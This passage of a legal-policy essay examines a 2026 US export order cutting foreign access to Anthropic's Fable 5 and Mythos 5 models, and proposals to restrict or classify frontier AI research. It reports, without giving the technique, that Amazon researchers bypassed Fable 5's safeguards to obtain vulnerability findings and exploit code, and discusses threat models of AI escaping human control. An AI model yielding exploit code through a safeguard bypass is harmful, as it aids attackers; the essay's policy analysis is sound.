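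Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening, including Americans, whom Lutnick had not told it to cut off.

Mayer Brown identifies two legal powers that Lutnick relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The department's export regulations also let it notify a company that it needs a license if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. This notice, which lawyers call an "is informed" letter, takes effect immediately without a judge's approval, whereas in 1979 the government had to persuade Warren before it could stop a magazine from publishing.

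Press accounts differ on whether Lutnick gave a reason. A Bloomberg report in Business Standard says he gave no basis for the restrictions. A Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, says he acted because officials feared such diversion. Lutnick seems to have named the general danger described in the regulation but given no facts about these models. Anthropic complains in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that he provided no specific details.

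Anthropic learned in conversation that Amazon, which invests in the company and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts of how serious the bypass was. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, claimed that it made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had revealed only minor vulnerabilities that were already known.

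Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all of them, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. If so, a foreign intelligence service lost very little when Fable 5 became unavailable. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions.

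The government also reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities, which is hard to reconcile with a concern about the abilities. Some people suspected a vendetta because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, publicly celebrated the order. A more charitable explanation is that officials acted on the one bypass they had heard about.

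### Whether using a model is an export

The order's legal basis depends on what Anthropic would be exporting. Rozenshtein thinks the weights are the best fit, because they are the technology itself. But users of a hosted model never receive the weights, so a control on weights would apply only to Anthropic's foreign employees who handle them. They might include people the company needed to repair the safeguards.

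Individual answers could also fall under the regulations, which cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items. However, Lutnick named the models, not any class of answers, and did not specify which controlled items the answers would help anyone build.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers whether using a model falls under the rule that "releasing" technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. In 2016 the Commerce Department said that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Someone who sends Fable 5 a question sees only the reply. The department had already told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests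 that its members thought the department lacked this power.

The government's best reply is that remote use can transfer some of a model's abilities even if the weights stay where they are. In a practice called distillation, a competitor sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories do this. The essay answers that the regulations exclude object code from the same rule, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The comparison is good, and it makes the claim that all use is a release look weak.

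The order also covered far more people than the regulation it cited. That regulation concerns military intelligence users from a short list of countries, whereas Lutnick restricted every foreigner. In a June 18 letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four members of the House asked what facts supported the finding of risk, whether other public models had the same abilities, and whether the department had followed the consultation and notice procedure in the 2018 Act. They also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted.

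No court answered these questions. Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 because it had lost access to Fable 5, but dropped the case after the government withdrew the order (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*).

### How access returned

Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated. In a letter on June 26, Lutnick allowed it to supply Mythos 5 to a list of partners and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list included more than 100 American institutions. The letter did not mention Fable 5, so the government cleared Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, first. This makes sense if the government was mainly concerned about who used the model, because it knew who the partners were.

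Meanwhile Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also interrupts more harmless programming work. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models, and access returned the next day.

According to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic agreed to Lutnick's conditions that it look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models. Lutnick also reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to LB.ua's *США скасували обмеження щодо доступу для іноземців до найпотужніших ШІ-моделей компанії Anthropic* (2026), which cites Reuters.

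Like KMS Fusion around 1970, Anthropic accepted the government's terms, so nobody had to establish whether the government could have imposed them. The agreement also covers models that did not yet exist, so it gave the government some influence over future releases, which no statute had clearly done.

A suspension of 18 days is easier to defend than a permanent ban. A credible company had told officials that a safeguard had failed, and officials could lift the suspension if the report turned out to be exaggerated. Such an order also suits a hosted model, because its developer can switch it off within hours. Forrest points out that action after release may not work for models whose weights are already public.

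But the order was far broader than the officials' concern, which was one technique in one field. It took the models away from people who used them to write, translate or study. Warren's injunction, by comparison, covered only the technical passages of one article. The dispute ended with a better classifier, which the government could have demanded while leaving the model's other functions available. Sacks would answer that officials did ask for a repair first. The public record does not settle whether they did.

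Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a statute with a fair and transparent process. The executive order of June 2 created only a voluntary review, and Forrest expects the government to classify the tests that determine which models the review covers. Developers would then face the same uncertainty as authors under the born secret rule.

### GPT-6 Astra and access by function

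OpenAI had also limited a model that June, when it first offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, approved of extensive safety tests but wrote that he did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers".

In September 2026 OpenAI tried a different arrangement for GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for cyber risk under its own safety framework. According to its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the release began with selected organizations and was to reach paying ChatGPT users and businesses within days. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, and OpenAI reserved the full cyber functions for a small group of testers.

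Anthropic had divided its model in much the same way when it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Restricting by function disrupts ordinary users much less than withdrawing a model does, and it lets defenders use the dangerous functions to find and repair weaknesses. This approach resembles the old access permits, which let companies use sensitive data if they accepted the Commission's security rules.

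The weakness of this arrangement is that everyone has access to the same underlying model, and only the safeguards keep the public from using its dangerous abilities. The June dispute was about whether such safeguards had held. Anthropic suspects that no developer can make them perfect. It proposes to rate each bypass by how much ability it adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can use it in an attack, and how easy it is to find. On this scale, a minor bypass would call for a repair, and only a severe one would call for anything like the June order.

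### Proposals to restrict AI research

Both the June order and Astra's safeguards concerned existing models. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, want to prevent much more capable ones from being built. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to stop development of AI much smarter than humans at every mental task. They fear that such a system would pursue its own goals and that people could not stop it.

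The United States and China would lead the agreement. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations in total, and would require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. The ban's limit is low, since training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times as many operations.

A limit on computing would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to get better models from the same amount of it. If better methods tripled the value of each operation every year, then after three years a training run at the legal limit would produce a model as capable as one that needs 27 times as much computing today. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict that research as well.

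Article VIII of the draft deals with this "restricted research", which covers work that advances AI toward superintelligence and work that would make the agreement harder to verify. The first type includes research on frontier models, on general-purpose abilities, and possibly on better AI chips. The second includes methods for training a model on many scattered computers, since inspectors could no longer detect training by looking for large data centers. Some restricted research would be "controlled", meaning it could continue under monitoring, and the rest would be banned.

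A technical body would coordinate the restrictions under an Executive Council initially made up of the United States and China, so the line between permitted and forbidden research could move as the field changed. By contrast, the definition of Restricted Data is in a statute, and its wording has not changed since 1954.

Mark and Scher discuss a related proposal for the United States alone, drawing directly on the Atomic Energy Act. They compare AI chips to fissile material and write that "algorithmic advances are the nuclear science". Under the proposal, agencies could classify certain kinds of AI research, including private research, and anyone who published it would face consequences like those for publishing other secrets. The proposal is meant to prevent disasters from AI systems that escape human control, keep dangerous methods from criminals and terrorists, and protect America's lead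 over its rivals.

Mark and Scher's scheme seems milder than the born secret rule in one respect, because an agency would first have to designate a kind of research. The draft treaty is harsher than the rule because it forbids the research itself, whereas the Atomic Energy Act punishes people for sharing or acquiring a bomb design, not for working one out. The Act is therefore a precedent for controlling what researchers tell other people, but a weak one for stopping them from working on a subject.

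### How inspectors would detect forbidden research

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check that nobody was breaking such a ban, but leaves open what the ban should cover. Aaron Scher also worked on the draft treaty and on the legal paper with Mark, so the three papers develop one person's line of thought and are not independent support for it.

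Small experiments are the hardest to detect. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind two AI models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these innovations with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, a common AI chip, or around 10^21 operations. Scher considers clusters of this size effectively undetectable. The draft treaty would also allow them, because it lets people keep up to 16 such chips outside monitored facilities and requires no approval for runs below 10^22 operations. Controls on chips would therefore miss much of the research that the treaty forbids.

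The research is easier to detect when someone tests an idea on a large model, because large tests need far more chips. Researchers need these tests because many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail at scale. The number of people who can advance the frontier is also limited. Estimates range from thousands to tens of millions, depending on who counts, but Scher thinks tens of thousands is reasonable.

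Scher lists 28 mechanisms for enforcing a ban, most of which involve watching people as well as machines. Governments could pay whistleblowers, as the American securities regulator already does, and offer their families asylum. Inspectors could interview researchers, search their computers under international warrants, and work full-time inside AI companies, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept inspectors at power plants since 1978. AI systems could scan companies' code for forbidden work, and officials could review papers before publication. He also includes lie detectors and sting operations, but acknowledges that some of his mechanisms might prove undesirable.

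He estimates that outlawing the research would reduce the effort devoted to it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. He calls this figure speculative, but a large drop is plausible because most companies obey the law and investors would leave. AI systems might do a growing share of the remaining research. These systems are easy to copy and hard to find, although monitoring them raises fewer objections than monitoring people.

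The Atomic Energy Commission never needed anything this intrusive for private research because it controlled the nuclear material, employed most of the experts, and dealt with only a handful of companies. An amateur whose bomb design the Department of Energy overlooked still had no plutonium, whereas an AI researcher with a forbidden idea needs only more ordinary chips to pursue it.

### The constitutional test

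Mark and Scher support restrictions on dangerous AI, so their account of the legal obstacles deserves some weight. They consider the Atomic Energy Act a reasonable administrative precedent, in that it shows how Congress can give an agency power to classify research done outside the government. Congress would have to pass a new law for AI, because courts expect an agency to have clear authority before it decides questions of great national importance. Even then, the agency's normal procedures might be too slow for the field.

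The First Amendment is a greater obstacle. Mark and Scher conclude that it protects academic research on AI and probably commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly. An order not to publish such research would be a classic prior restraint, so the government would have to show direct, immediate and irreparable harm under the Pentagon Papers test.

They think a rule requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model would be more likely to survive in court. Courts could treat it as an administrative prior restraint, a licensing system that can be lawful if it includes enough procedural safeguards. A ban on large training runs might be even easier to defend, because it regulates the use of computers rather than publication. A treaty would not remove the constitutional problem with restricting published research, since American courts hold treaties to the Constitution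 too.

Mark and Scher write that the fate of a classification scheme may depend on convincing a court that misaligned AI meets the test. This would be very hard to show for almost any single paper. Another team would have to use the paper's method to build a far more capable system, which would then have to escape control and cause a catastrophe. Each of these steps might take years or never happen, so the harm is neither direct nor immediate.

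The danger that MIRI's researchers describe also comes from many discoveries together. If 10,000 research results jointly raised the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points, and each contributed equally, suppressing one would reduce the risk by only 1 in 100,000. A judge who looked at one paper at a time would never find enough danger to ban it, even if the total danger were real and enormous. Defenders of classification can fairly say that the legal test was not designed for this kind of harm. But to set that test aside, a court would have to accept something like Warren's disparity of risk for a whole science, and judges have good reason to resist that.

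### Training methods compared with bomb design

Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act after atomic bombs had destroyed two cities and shown what the restricted knowledge could do. Nobody has built a superintelligent AI, and experts disagree about whether one would be dangerous. On June 30, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US gov't lifts restrictions on powerful AI models, Anthropic says*. But he was talking about what existing models can do, which supports controlling those models more than it supports classifying research.

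Bomb design is also a small subject with few peaceful uses. The Act's other categories of restricted data are broader, covering reactors and enrichment, but still concern only a few industries. The methods used to train AI models support almost everything the models do, from translation to programming and medicine. Restricting these methods would resemble the attempt to control private cryptography, but would affect many more people.

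Restricting AI research could also hinder work on safety. The experiments in which Anthropic and O'Brien and colleagues removed dangerous knowledge from training data were research on training methods. Officials could allow such work under the treaty's "controlled" category, but they would have to distinguish it from research that makes models more capable, and one technique may improve both safety and capability. In 1946, Congress gave up on a similar distinction between science and technique.

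The physicists' self-censorship before 1945 is a better precedent for the proponents, and Mark and Scher cite it. It began before anyone knew whether a bomb would work, yet the secrecy may have hurt the German program, which suggests that secrecy about a speculative danger can be worthwhile. But the physicists chose it themselves, as war approached and then during it, and the subject was small enough for one committee to handle.

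Scher and colleagues answer the complaint about breadth by arguing that superintelligence is uniquely dangerous, though they accept that bans are usually a poor way to deal with dangerous technology. They write that many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10%, and that governments impose strict rules on nuclear power for far smaller risks. They admit that their treaty would give up real benefits, could assist authoritarian governments and would sacrifice America's lead. The public would keep existing AI systems but lose future improvements.

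This argument is strong if the estimate is roughly right and the treaty would work. A 10% chance of extinction would justify very large sacrifices, and it would be odd to reject a remedy just because it affects many people. However, the estimate is a collection of opinions, and there are no past cases to check it against. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI surpasses humans at all tasks, so most gave a lower figure.

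The argument also depends on other countries joining. Scher and colleagues calculate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. An American law that only classified research would probably gain less time, since laboratories abroad could continue to publish. The scale of the danger may therefore justify a broad international ban but not a domestic secrecy law modeled on the Atomic Energy Act.
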